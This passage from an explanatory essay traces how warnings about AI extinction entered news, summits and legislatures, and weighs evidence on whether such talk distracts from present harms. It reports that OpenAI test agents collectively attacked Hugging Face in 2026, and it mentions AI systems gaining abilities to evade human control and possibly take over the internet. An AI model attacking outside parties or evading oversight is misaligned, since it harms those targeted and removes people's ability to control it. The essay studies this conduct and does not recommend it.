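More warnings followed in May. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, left Google to speak freely about the dangers of AI. Columbia Journalism Review's examples of coverage that critics found overheated include a headline reporting that the "godfather of AI" thought AI could kill humans. Altman told a United States Senate committee that AI could do significant harm and asked for regulation. On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global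 priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton, Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it.

The extinction statement committed its signatories to much less than the pause letter had. It proposed no remedy, so people could sign it whether they wanted a treaty, a licensing system or more research. An executive could sign without promising to change anything at work. This made broad agreement easier to reach but left unclear what the signatories had agreed to do.

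Newspaper coverage had shifted towards the dangers of AI before the statement appeared. Roe and Perkins collected 671 British headlines about ChatGPT and other AI published between 1 January and 30 May 2023. The monthly total rose from 38 in January to 195 in May. The table shows the themes they developed from reading the headlines.

| Theme of headline | Share of 671 headlines |
|---|---|
| Impending danger | 37% |
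| Explanation or product news | 26% |
| Benefits of AI | 13% |
| Errors and misuse | 11% |
| Journalists' experiments | 4% |
| Humour | 4% |
| Unclassified | 5% |

"Impending danger" was the largest theme, at 37 per cent, but it covered quite different dangers. It included both a *Daily Mail* headline about AI putting a quarter of jobs at risk and one in *The Independent* about Musk's warning of "annihilation", so the figure does not show how often the British press mentioned extinction.

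The British government responded quickly to the warnings. The prime minister, Rishi Sunak, met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic on 24 May and two weeks later announced an international summit, which took place at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, joined the European Union in declaring that the most capable models had the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Their declaration also mentioned bias and privacy. Sunak set up an institute to test advanced models, so the government now had staff and a budget for addressing concerns about loss of control.

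### From summits to a call for prohibition

Governments later moved away from this emphasis. The second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, still concentrated on safety, but the third, in Paris in February 2025, was called the "AI Action Summit". There the American vice-president, JD Vance, said he had come to talk about opportunity rather than safety. The fourth, in New Delhi in February 2026, was called the "AI Impact Summit".

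Campaigners meanwhile raised their demands. On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published the *Statement on Superintelligence*, which called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely and the public strongly supported it. The pause letter had asked companies to pause for six months, whereas this prohibition had no fixed end date and could be lifted only with public support. The signatories ranged from Hinton and Bengio to Prince Harry and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump.

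Some British parliamentarians soon used the same language. The independent MP Iqbal Mohamed opened a debate on AI safety on 10 December 2025 (Parallel Parliament, 2025). On 8 January 2026 the Conservative peer Lord Fairfax of Cameron told the House of Lords that the advent of superintelligence was "the most pressing issue facing humanity". In his question to the government, he cited the head of MI5, Britain's domestic security service, who had warned of future autonomous systems that might evade human oversight and control (Parallel Parliament, 2026).

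A House of Lords Library briefing was more cautious. It cited findings by the government's AI Security Institute, which Sunak had founded under an earlier name, that AI systems had improved at some of the abilities they would need to evade control. Experts disagreed about when, if ever, this kind of loss of control would become a significant risk, because nobody knew how quickly those abilities would advance or whether a system would use them.

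### An incident, a resignation and an election in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing AI agents, which are systems that carry out a series of actions on their own, when the agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. Four days later OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to its later *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), published in late August by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined in. According to the progressive news site Common Dreams, nobody knew what was happening until Hugging Face raised the alarm. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google then reported other hacking incidents.

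Earlier warnings about loss of control had described possible futures, but this incident actually happened and had a victim. It was still much less severe than the scenarios in those warnings. OpenAI contained the agents once it had identified them, and no one died.

Employees of AI companies also made their views public, some by signing an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. In early September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned and accused AI companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Common Dreams reports that his post received 153 million views in 36 hours. A view count measures how often a post appeared on a screen, not how many people read or believed it.

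Some of his colleagues agreed in public. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, put the chance that AI would kill all humans within a decade at more than 10 per cent. Samuel Marks, who works on safety there, wrote that senior employees were generally more concerned than junior ones.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September. He argued that developers should slow the improvement of AI models so that safety work could keep up. The Hugging Face incident was one of his main examples. He thought a more capable group of agents with similarly bad aims could have done catastrophic damage, and that within six to twelve months such a group might be able to take over the entire internet.

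His rivals' responses were unusually warm. Altman agreed and promised to give independent evaluators the same kind of access as employees. Musk wrote "Dario is right", and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind thought the essay pointed to the right path. Common Dreams notes that other chief executives were less supportive. President Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president.

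In a parallel debate in Britain, the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill against superintelligence drafted by the campaign group ControlAI, although Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI* notes that such bills very rarely become law. More than 70 MPs and peers urged the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support a ban. A columnist in The Jakarta Post saw this as part of a larger change. The columnist wrote that the politics of AI had focused on jobs, copyright, personal data and liability for about three years, but was now moving into national security, where governments are more willing to impose restrictions that cost money.

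The Democrats won both houses of Congress in the US elections on 3 November 2026, with at least 259 seats to 173 in the House of Representatives and 56 to 44 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Later that month Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that "superintelligence is arriving" and that people might lose control of it. He urged the industry to leave its default path and rejected a "handover" of society to AI.

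Wang's statement met with more scepticism than Amodei's had. The statistician Will Fithian, quoted by Common Dreams, agreed with much of it but pointed out that Wang had not promised that Meta would slow down, or asked governments to make it do so. Fithian wanted democratic governments, rather than the industry, to set the agenda. The physicist Chanda Prescod-Weinstein argued that no superintelligence is coming and that the danger lies in the people who control the technology.

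### What do counts of news and speeches show?

A list of famous letters and resignations can give a misleading picture of a debate because it leaves out everything else people were reading and saying. Researchers can check that picture with content analysis, in which they sort a large number of texts by topic or frame.

The four-part classification by Gilardi, Kasirzadeh and colleagues (2024), in *We need to understand the effect of narratives about generative AI*, is a useful starting point. (Generative AI produces text, images or other content.) They distinguish four narratives:

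- *Existential risk*: future systems could escape human control, with consequences as bad as extinction.
- *Effective accelerationism*: AI's benefits far outweigh its dangers, and existential risk is close to zero.
- *Immediate risks*: harms such as deepfake pornography are more pressing than speculation about extinction.
- *Balanced risks*: governments should deal with existential and immediate risks together.

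The researchers found a surge in articles about AI in 2023. Of the articles about generative AI, 46 per cent were negative, according to *Anita Gohdes* (2024), an announcement by the Hertie School, a co-author's university. This figure measures tone, so it doesn't distinguish negative stories about deepfakes from those about extinction. The four narratives are the researchers' description of the debate, and they give no count of how often each appeared.

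Other researchers have confirmed that coverage began to mention danger more often. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) compares 5,846 articles from before and after ChatGPT's release, using software that recognises the type of situation a sentence describes. The share of articles with at least one danger-related situation rose from 37.7 to 44.8 per cent. Fraud, abuse and unspecified threats accounted for most of the increase, so it is little evidence of growing attention to extinction.

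Allaham and colleagues come closest to measuring news coverage of extinction. They collected English-language articles about AI from January 2022 to October 2024 and used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to find and summarise the negative effects each one mentioned. This left 16,312 articles from 27 countries. Two of the researchers classified 1,060 summaries by hand, and GPT-4o then sorted the rest. An article could fall into several categories.

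| Kind of harm | Share of the 16,312 articles | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Societal | 50.6% | Lost jobs, election misinformation |
| Legal and rights-related | 32.9% | Privacy violations, discrimination |
| Cognitive | 14.2% | Over-reliance on AI, damage to self-worth |
| Content safety | 8.3% | Child abuse material, abusive messages |
| Existential | 7.2% | Extinction, loss of control |
| Environmental | 1.9% | Energy and water use |

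Existential risk ranked fifth of six categories of harm, even though the period included the pause letter, the extinction statement and the Bletchley summit. It appeared in about 1,180 articles, or 7.2 per cent of those that mentioned any harm. That is less than 3 per cent of the 42,853 articles the researchers began with, many of which mentioned no harm. Right-leaning outlets mentioned existential risk somewhat more often than left-leaning ones, in 9.1 per cent of articles that mentioned harm compared with 6.8 per cent.

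The percentages are rough. GPT-4o put 14.6 per cent of the hand-checked summaries into a plainly irrelevant category. The researchers could not retrieve about three-quarters of the articles they wanted, often because of paywalls. They also treated loss of control over the financial system as a societal risk, so some talk of loss of control may be in the first row. But the error would have to be very large for existential risk to rank first. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) also reports that coverage emphasised socioeconomic and environmental risks overall, although right-leaning American outlets concentrated on malicious uses of AI.

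Opinion writers in Swedish newspapers put more emphasis on short-term AI risks from 2022, contrary to the usual account of a shift towards extinction. Bruinsma and colleagues searched leading newspapers from 2000 to October 2023 and found 74 opinion pieces that were really about AI. Three researchers divided the pieces between them and classified each as mainly concerned with short-term risk (a concrete, current problem), long-term risk (a hypothetical scenario or an existential threat) or neither. Bruinsma and colleagues open their paper by noting how much media attention extinction had received since the pause letter, but their own data did not show the same trend in Sweden. The sample is small, however, and ends just before the Bletchley summit.

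In the most recent count, *Meeting the Coming Wave* (Chueri and Törnberg, 2026) analysed 1,514,950 speeches given in 33 national parliaments between 2023 and April 2026. It used a language model to identify speeches about AI and work, and to classify how speakers described the effects and what they wanted done. Such speeches became more common but were still under 1 per cent of the total in 2026. Of the responses proposed, 55.2 per cent were about encouraging AI through investment and adoption, 21.8 per cent about regulation or restriction, 20.6 per cent about training, and 2.3 per cent about compensating workers.

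Chueri and Törnberg show that jobs were gaining ground as a topic in parliaments during the years when, on the usual account, legislators were turning to superintelligence. They did not count speeches about extinction, so they cannot show which topic was growing faster. Most speakers who discussed AI and work wanted more AI, which shows how much the average parliamentary speech differs from the Lords debate of January 2026.

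All of these counts end before July 2026, so they can't be used to judge whether the Hugging Face incident or Coxon's resignation made loss of control a leading topic. Up to then, long-term risks appear to have joined a growing debate in which present harms were still discussed more often.

### Insiders, incidents and elections

Insiders' statements are the best-documented cause of the change, because politicians quote them. One MP, in a speech reproduced by Parallel Parliament, read the full extinction statement to the House of Commons, along with warnings from Hinton and the computer scientist Stuart Russell. He said that these were professional experts and that repeating their words was not scaremongering. After Wang's post, the Democratic congresswoman Yassamin Ansari asked how many more of the industry's engineers and scientists would have to warn Congress before it regulated the industry.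 Senator Bernie Sanders cited Hinton to make the same case.

Legislators may depend on insiders because few can assess the technology themselves. The Prospect columnist who argues this compares AI with the financial derivatives that hardly any MPs understood before the 2008 crash. The evidence is thin, since the columnist asked ChatGPT which of the 650 MPs had real expertise and got one name. But the argument would explain why a warning from an AI company carries more weight than the same warning from a campaigner. It also explains Fithian's unease, because the people with the most authority to describe the danger have a large financial interest in how governments respond.

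Politicians often look for experts who support what they already think, so quoting an expert does not prove that the expert persuaded them. Sanders and a House colleague introduced a bill to ban superintelligence on 3 September, before Coxon resigned, so Coxon's post cannot have prompted it.

Product launches also attract attention, even without a warning. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC, 2025) counted 293,729 mainstream articles on generative AI between January 2022 and July 2025. Coverage first peaked in January 2023, after ChatGPT's launch, and peaked again in May 2023 and early 2024. The JRC linked these peaks partly to technological advances. The May peak also coincided with Altman's testimony and the extinction statement, and article counts cannot separate the effect of these warnings from that of technological advances.

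Incidents changed the debate more than they started it. The October 2025 statement and the British debates that followed came before the attack on Hugging Face, so the demand for a ban did not depend on the attack. Amodei says the attack influenced him, and he then influenced other executives. The attack also gave legislators something specific to prepare for. In November, members of both American parties formed an AI safety caucus in the House, and Lau and colleagues report that it will act as a rapid-response group when AI systems malfunction or are compromised.

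The public reaction to the incident is harder to measure. Common Dreams describes concern that had been building since July and peaked after Coxon's resignation almost two months later. People may respond more to someone giving up a job than to a technical disclosure, or the disclosure may have prepared them to believe Coxon. No published study distinguishes between these explanations.

The evidence that electoral competition shifted the debate is strong for AI in general and weak for extinction. Lau and colleagues think voters gave lawmakers a mandate to address AI, citing an exit poll in which more than half said that AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice. But voters angry about a nearby data centre and voters afraid of superintelligence would both have given that answer. The candidates' promises that Lau and colleagues mention from around the country were about data centres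 and digital surveillance. The Democrats also had many other advantages in a midterm election under a Republican president, so their victory is by itself little evidence of voters' views on AI.

Chueri and Törnberg provide better evidence that party competition affects how politicians talk about AI. Opposition parties were more likely than governing parties to present AI as a threat to workers and to call for regulation, even after controlling for ideology, country and year. This is what one would expect if politicians use AI to attack governments. Ideology mattered too. Radical-left parties most clearly supported restriction, while radical-right parties joined conservatives and liberals in promoting adoption, even though workers threatened by automation are more likely than others to vote for the radical right.

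### Present harms stayed in the debate

Data centres were the clearest example in 2026. Allaham and colleagues found environmental harm in fewer than 2 per cent of the news articles they studied, which ended in October 2024. By 2026, candidates across the United States were campaigning on data centres' demand for land, water and electricity. The fastest-growing topic of the period may therefore have been a present harm that had rarely appeared in earlier news coverage.

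Jobs also remained prominent in the debate. In October 2025, the same month as the call to prohibit superintelligence, Sanders released a report warning that AI and automation could eliminate nearly 100 million American jobs in a decade. Amodei's essay listed serious economic disruption as a risk of AI, alongside loss of control, cyberattacks and bioterrorism.

Child safety and sexual abuse drew attention because of images made by Grok, the chatbot from Musk's company xAI. In January 2026 the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok had produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, about 23,000 of which appeared to show children. The Labour MP Anneliese Dodds raised the images in the Commons in May, in an exchange recorded by Westminster Brief. She pointed out that the AI Security Institute's pre-release testing of models had not prevented them, and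 that even Bannon now wanted such vetting to be compulsory. Dodds used a present harm to argue for a measure that people worried about loss of control also support.

Many politicians now raise both kinds of harm together. Fortune (2026) found political leaders worried about both superintelligence and digital sovereignty, meaning dependence on foreign technology. In one sentence of his November response to Wang, Sanders asked the new Democratic majority for a national moratorium on data centres, a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence.

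## Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

Three large experiments from 2024 suggest that reading about extinction doesn't make people much less worried about present harms. It is less certain whether such talk diverts editors, funders and legislators from those harms, because the evidence about them is indirect.

The distraction hypothesis is the claim that talk of existential risk reduces attention to present harms. It can be true or false whether or not the risk is real. A committee might respond to a sound warning about superintelligence by discussing it at a hearing that would otherwise have covered wrongful arrests. A baseless warning might not change the committee's agenda.

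### How the distraction would work

News coverage is limited, so a story about extinction may displace one about biased software. Nature's *Stop talking about tomorrow’s AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*, an editorial from June 2023, complained that doomsday talk was dominating debates about AI. It argued that fear of an all-powerful machine encourages countries to race to build one, which attracts investment to technology companies and weakens the case for regulating them. It also argued that such talk lets a small group of similar executives and technologists dominate the discussion, while other communities go unheard. This last complaint is about who gets to speak, so it would still apply if the executives talked only about bias.

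Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League to campaign against biased AI, said later that year that treating hypothetical harms as more important than existing ones shifts resources and legislative attention.

In the Scientific American article *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, Alex Hanna of the DAIR Institute and the linguist Emily Bender described how talk of extinction might mislead regulators. They listed harms that AI was already doing, including wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography, discrimination in housing and health care, and wage theft by software that manages workers. In their account, company laboratories publish unreliable research that exaggerates what their models can do, people who fear extinction cite it, and regulators end up studying imaginary scenarios. Their example was the voluntary commitments that AI executives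 made to President Biden in the summer of 2023. They considered the commitments toothless and thought the wording hinted at an apocalypse instead of emphasising real harms.

Part of this argument has become harder to defend. Hanna and Bender compared language models to enormous Magic 8 Balls, the fortune-telling toys, and denied that the models could reason. That is hard to reconcile with GPT-6 Astra's results on games it had never seen. But a person arrested because of a faulty face match suffers the same injustice however capable other AI systems become.

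Other critics think extinction talk makes the technology look impressive even when it sounds hostile. Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech, uses "criti-hype" for criticism that accepts a company's exaggerated claims and treats them as alarming. Vice's *Big Tech Wants You to Think AI Will Kill Us All* applied the idea to AI. The historian David Brock makes a similar point with the phrase "wishful worries", meaning problems people would be lucky to have. An example is worrying about how to restrain a machine that can do anything when existing machines misidentify suspects. This argument assumes that the feared machine is unlikely, so it doesn't apply if superintelligence is coming soon.

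### Do companies benefit from fear?

Many critics suspect that AI companies welcome the distraction. *Views on AI aren't binary* (2023) lists ways they might benefit. Talk of extinction makes a product sound powerful, which helps with publicity and investment. It gives executives influence over frightened regulators. It also lets a company call for rules on hypothetical future systems that wouldn't apply to the ones it already sells, and draws attention away from legal questions such as surveillance and copyright, over which artists can already sue.

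*Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI* (Quanta Magazine, 2026) reports that the historian Yuval Noah Harari has often told a frightening story about GPT-4 that closely follows OpenAI's system card, a document describing a model's training and failures. OpenAI's version left out the prompts and interventions of the humans running the test. Companies publish these cards voluntarily, and the article suggests that the fear the cards inspire is better advertising than any they could buy. Newport's *Dear AI Companies* compares the companies to an imaginary Ford Motor Company that warns its trucks might burst into flames and says it can do nothing while less cautious manufacturers exist. According to the BBC's *Why AI companies want you to be afraid of them*, technology leaders reply that they are only warning people about an inevitable future, and that safety is a top priority.

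The fact that companies could benefit from talk of extinction does not show that they have, or that work on present harms has suffered as a result. Funding for generative AI grew almost eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, as talk of extinction increased. But Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, find no evidence that the talk led to the funding, and think it more likely that ChatGPT caused the growth in both. They add that even if the talk had attracted the money, some of it could have paid for work on current problems. They also point out that academics, politicians and people from civil society signed the extinction statement, and that many of them had nothing to sell. Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which organised the pause letter, so he has a stake in the answer too.

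Companies can also use the distraction argument. A company that expects strict controls on powerful models has an obvious reason to say that the real problems lie elsewhere. Swoboda and colleagues quote Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, who said that current issues deserved full attention and was sceptical of futuristic predictions. Aidan Gomez, who runs the AI company Cohere, criticised the focus on existential risk at the Bletchley summit.

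If companies encouraged talk of extinction to avoid regulation, the plan has partly backfired. By late 2026 legislators in Washington and London had introduced bills to ban superintelligence, the product several of these companies are trying to build. A leading company might still welcome rules that smaller rivals could not afford to follow. Even a sincere-sounding request for regulation can therefore be self-interested, but that does not make the company's warning false.

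### The reply to *Nature*

The economics blog Marginal Revolution soon complained in *Nature on AGI risk* (2023) that the editorial had dismissed concerns about AGI without engaging with them. The philosopher Huw Price gave the fullest reply in *Big bang, low bar* (2024), arguing from the risk-management principle that the more disastrous a possible failure is, the more improbable it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it.

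Price's main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986, killing its crew of seven. Engineers had warned that cold weather could cause the rubber seals in the booster rockets to fail, but managers overruled them. NASA's management said it aimed for no more than 1 catastrophic failure in 100,000 launches, while engineers put the risk at about 1 in 100. Price suggests that the acceptable risk from a technology that could kill everyone should be no higher than that of a serious accident on a commercial flight, which he puts at about 1 in 10 million. Anyone who wants to set the risk aside therefore has to be extremely confident, and he thinks *Nature* could not have had the expertise to justify that confidence.

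Price anticipates the objection that this principle would forbid almost anything, since someone can always imagine a catastrophe with a tiny probability. He answers that the probabilities people give for AI disaster are far from tiny. In one survey of machine learning researchers, the median respondent gave a 5 per cent chance that human-level AI would lead to an outcome such as extinction. These figures are only expert guesses, but Price replies that decisions about new risks usually have to rely on such guesses.

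*Nature* had contrasted "fearmongering narratives" with "serious discussion about actual risks". Price's principle, which sets a low bar for taking a risk seriously, is a strong answer to that. It is less helpful on distraction, because it does not help a legislator with ten hearings decide how many to devote to that risk. Price recognises that time and money are limited, and recommends studying short-term and long-term risks together, as do Brauner and Chan (2023) in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*. But he has no evidence on whether attention to one has reduced attention to the other.

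A critic can accept the principle but dispute the probability. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) argues that in sixty years nobody has observed recursive self-improvement or strategic misalignment (an AI system deliberately working against human aims). It concludes that people should consider near-term catastrophe improbable and give priority to lost jobs, bias and concentrated computing power. That argument was stronger in December 2025 than it is now, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 broke into a real company, although they were not superintelligent.

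### Three experiments with headlines

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), two political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested the hypothesis directly in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three online experiments with 10,800 participants in total, and preregistered all three, recording their hypotheses before seeing the results. They surveyed 3,000 Americans on 1 February 2024 (Study 1), 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons on 21 May (Study 2), and 4,800 Americans on 13 June (Study 3). Nobody took part in more than one study.

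Each study had four groups. Three read five headlines with short introductory texts: one group read about existential risks, one about immediate risks such as bias and misinformation, and one about AI's benefits. The fourth, the control, saw no headlines. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in writing style would not affect the answers.

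Participants then rated various outcomes. The capability question asked how likely AI was to cause, or be capable of causing, a given problem. After Study 1, Hoes and Gilardi realised that this might mix up how probable a problem is with how bad it would be, so in Study 2 they asked separately about likelihood (whether it would happen within ten years) and impact (how significant it would be if it did). In Study 3 they asked all three questions.

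The table shows the effect of the existential headlines, in points on the scale. A negative value in the last seven rows would suggest that the headlines distract from present harms.

| What participants rated | Study and scale | Effect | P value | Adjusted P value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existential risks: capability | Study 1, 1 to 5 | +0.28 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Existential risks: capability | Study 3, 1 to 5 | +0.25 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
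| Existential risks: capability | Study 3, 1 to 10 | +0.31 | 0.04 | 0.25 |
| Immediate risks: capability | Study 1, 1 to 5 | +0.18 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Immediate risks: capability | Study 3, 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.02 | 0.22 |
| Immediate risks: capability | Study 3, 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.27 | 0.56 |
| Immediate risks: likelihood | Study 2, 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.03 | 0.37 |
| Immediate risks: likelihood | Study 3, 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
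| Immediate risks: impact | Study 2, 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.00 | 0.051 |
| Immediate risks: impact | Study 3, 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.45 | 0.67 |

A P value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect. (A value of 0.00 means less than 0.005.) Researchers usually take a result seriously if its P value is below 0.05, but that rule fails when they run many tests. Hoes and Gilardi had 69 hypotheses, so even if none were true, about three would pass by luck (5 per cent of 69 is 3.45). Adjusting for multiple tests raises each P value, so a result has to be stronger to fall below 0.05.

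As expected, the existential headlines raised the capability ratings for existential risk in both studies that measured them. They didn't consistently lower concern about immediate risks. Six of the seven estimated effects on that concern were positive, including the only one that remained significant after adjustment, which came from Study 1. If anything, reading about one danger of AI may make people slightly more worried about others.

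The exception is the fall of 0.42 in the perceived impact of immediate risks in Study 2. Its adjusted P value of 0.051 narrowly misses the usual threshold, but the evidence is hardly weaker than it would be at 0.049. The same participants rated immediate risks as more likely, though that result was much weaker after adjustment. A contrast effect might explain the fall in perceived impact, since a biased loan decision may seem less serious to someone who has just read about the end of humanity. But the fall did not recur when the researchers repeated the question with more people in Study 3.

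### How much distraction could they have missed?

Study 3 did not find a distraction effect, but it could have missed a small one. The published figures allow a rough estimate of how small. A P value of 0.45 means that the estimate of 0.11 lies about 0.76 standard errors from zero, so one standard error is about 0.15. A 95 per cent interval extends about two standard errors in each direction, from roughly −0.18 to 0.40. The data are therefore compatible with a fall of up to about 0.18 points on a ten-point scale, which would happen if 18 people in every 100 lowered their rating by one point and everyone else stayed the same. A fall as large as the 0.42 in Study 2 is well outside the range.

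The same calculation for Study 2 gives an interval of −0.71 to −0.13 at its widest. The two intervals barely overlap, so chance alone does not explain the difference very well. Half of the participants in Study 2 were British, while all of those in Study 3 were American. Participants in Study 2 also rated one randomly chosen statement about each kind of outcome, while those in Study 3 rated every statement. Either difference might matter, and a British replication of Study 3 would help to show which.

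Participants also rated existential risks about the same as immediate risks on the impact scale, although human extinction would presumably be worse than biased hiring. They may have rated immediate risks so high that the scale left little room above them, or they may not have had literal extinction in mind.

The ratings also measure attention imperfectly. A person can rate both bias and extinction eight out of ten and still read only about extinction. Hoes and Gilardi asked participants in the earlier studies to rank outcomes, but their article tests the distraction hypothesis with ratings, so attention could shift without the change appearing in the table.

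More importantly, the researchers decided which headlines everyone saw. In real life, an editor who runs a story about superintelligence may drop one about benefit fraud software. The experiments could not detect this displacement, because it happens before readers see anything. They also could not show what months of such headlines would do, how legislators or funders respond, or whether readers have reacted differently since the Hugging Face attack and the resignations of 2026. Hoes states the conclusion more cautiously in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* than in her article's title, saying that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

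### News, summits and laws

*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) accepts that the experiments are evidence against distraction in individuals, but notes that they don't show what happens to institutional agendas, funding and regulation. It cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can create a "visibility gap" around documented harms.

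This is much harder to study, because nobody can observe what institutions would have done without the warnings. Interest in AI of every kind also rose sharply after ChatGPT, so if attention to bias grew in 2023, it might have grown more without the talk of extinction.

Existential risk came up in so few of the news articles Allaham and colleagues examined that it could not have displaced most coverage of present harms, though it may have taken some of the most prominent spots.

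The Bletchley summit is probably the best evidence that talk of extinction does draw attention away from present harms. Three of its four roundtables on risk covered subjects related to existential risk, and one covered democracy, human rights and fairness. The organisers said that existing international processes and national governments were better placed to deal with bias and misinformation. That division of labour may be sensible, but it left few chances for a person wronged by an algorithm to raise the matter at the year's most prominent meeting on AI.

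Biden's executive order on AI, issued the same week, is evidence against the distraction argument. It addressed bias, fraud, privacy and job losses as well as the most powerful models, and Buolamwini called it comprehensive. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist who had once made that argument, later said publicly that he had been wrong. He had worried that campaigners against extinction would crowd out those against present harms, but from the executive order onwards he saw the two groups benefit from each other, even though they were generally unwilling to work together.

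American states show a similar pattern. In *Regulating AI*, Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues (2026) analysed all 18 reports that state AI committees had published. They found that 61 per cent raised discrimination and toxic content, and none raised the possibility of AI pursuing its own goals. The committees consistently emphasised AI's benefits more than its risks, and their discussions of risk tended to be cursory. If present harms got too little attention in these reports, optimism about AI is a more likely reason than fear of extinction. But since the reports did not discuss AI pursuing its own goals, they cannot show how discussing it affects legislators' attention to present harms.

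### Money, searches and research

Grants to organisations that work on present harms continued after the warnings of spring 2023. The Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League a five-year grant of $570,000 in 2021 and a three-year grant of $1.33 million in August 2023. It gave the DAIR Institute a three-year grant of $1 million in 2021 and a two-year grant of $1.1 million in August 2023. In November 2023, ten American philanthropies announced more than $200 million for work on present harms, without saying when they would spend it. But foundations can take many months to approve a grant, so some of these decisions may predate the warnings. The figures also come from a handful of donors and do not cover the period after 2023.

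Google searches show a similar pattern. Interest in prominent critics of present harms and their organisations mostly held steady or rose after the warnings. In a simple statistical model of searches since January 2022, a rise in interest in existential risk was associated with more searches for the Algorithmic Justice League and fewer for copyright, with no clear effect on most other topics. The apparent effect on copyright is consistent with the suspicion that companies would like people to forget about it. But the model assumes that nothing except general interest in AI influenced both sets of searches, and a single news event could have done so. People who search for a campaigner's name may also only want to know what the argument is about.

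Research on a neighbouring topic shows how difficult it is to prove displacement. *The Algorithmic Blind Spot* (2026) compares work on robot rights, a speculative subject, with work on documented algorithmic harms. The two fields produced similar amounts of research but differed substantially in funding and policy influence. Even so, the paper states that its evidence does not show that attention to robot rights displaced research on algorithmic harms.

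Few AI safety papers are about extinction, although critics accuse this field more often than any other of neglecting present harms for the sake of extinction. *Whose Safety?* (2026) examined 2,182 AI safety papers and found that 28, or 1.3 per cent, dealt with catastrophic risk. None of the papers named Black communities, although researchers have documented harms to them in health care, hiring and speech recognition. Most described what a model does, such as producing a bad output or failing under attack, without saying whom it hurts, and 37 per cent did not describe any harm. Studies of racial harm usually appear as work on bias or ethics instead. If fear of extinction has brought money into AI safety, little of it seems to have paid for research on either extinction or racism, though a count of papers cannot show where the money came from.

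## Can present harms and long-term risks be described in one vocabulary?

People can describe present harms and long-term risks in one vocabulary if they say which systems cause a harm, when it would affect people, how certain it is and how bad it would be. The usual labels, "near-term" and "long-term", don't separate these questions. Clearer terms would remove some misunderstandings, but people would still disagree about how AI will develop and whose problems should come first.

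### Four questions behind two labels

The labels come from a division among researchers. Baum (2018), in *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence*, described a dispute between "presentists", who called for attention to near-term AI, and "futurists", who called for attention to long-term AI. He thought there were better things to focus on than this dispute.

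Two years later, Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, pointed out that researchers used the labels inconsistently. One guide to careers in AI policy defined near-term issues by date, as those society is already grappling with, but defined long-term issues by technology, as those that arise mainly when AI is much more advanced. Prunkl and Whittlestone separate four questions:

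- *Capabilities*: does the harm come from current AI systems or from much more advanced ones?
- *Impacts*: do people feel the effects soon or much later?
- *Certainty*: do researchers understand the harm well, or is it speculative?
- *Extremity*: how large is the harm?

Each answer is a point on a scale. The table applies the four questions to four harms. The placements are rough, and people would dispute some of them.

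| Harm | Systems that cause it | When people feel it | Certainty | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongful arrest after a false face match | Current | Now | Documented cases | Grave for each victim |
| Lasting loss of privacy through data collection | Current | Now and for decades | Collection is documented, lasting effects are uncertain | Moderate for each person, but could affect almost everyone |
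| Mass unemployment | More capable than today's | Disputed: years or decades | Forecasts conflict | Severe for millions, but governments could soften it |
| Extinction caused by superintelligence | Far more capable than today's | Disputed: years, decades or never | Speculative, and experts disagree | Everyone dies |

Only wrongful arrest has the same label in every column of the table. Loss of privacy comes from current systems but may last for generations. Prunkl and Whittlestone think researchers neglect such cases when they treat the age of the technology and the timing of its effects as the same thing. They also ask whether unjust decisions by today's algorithms could make inequality permanent.

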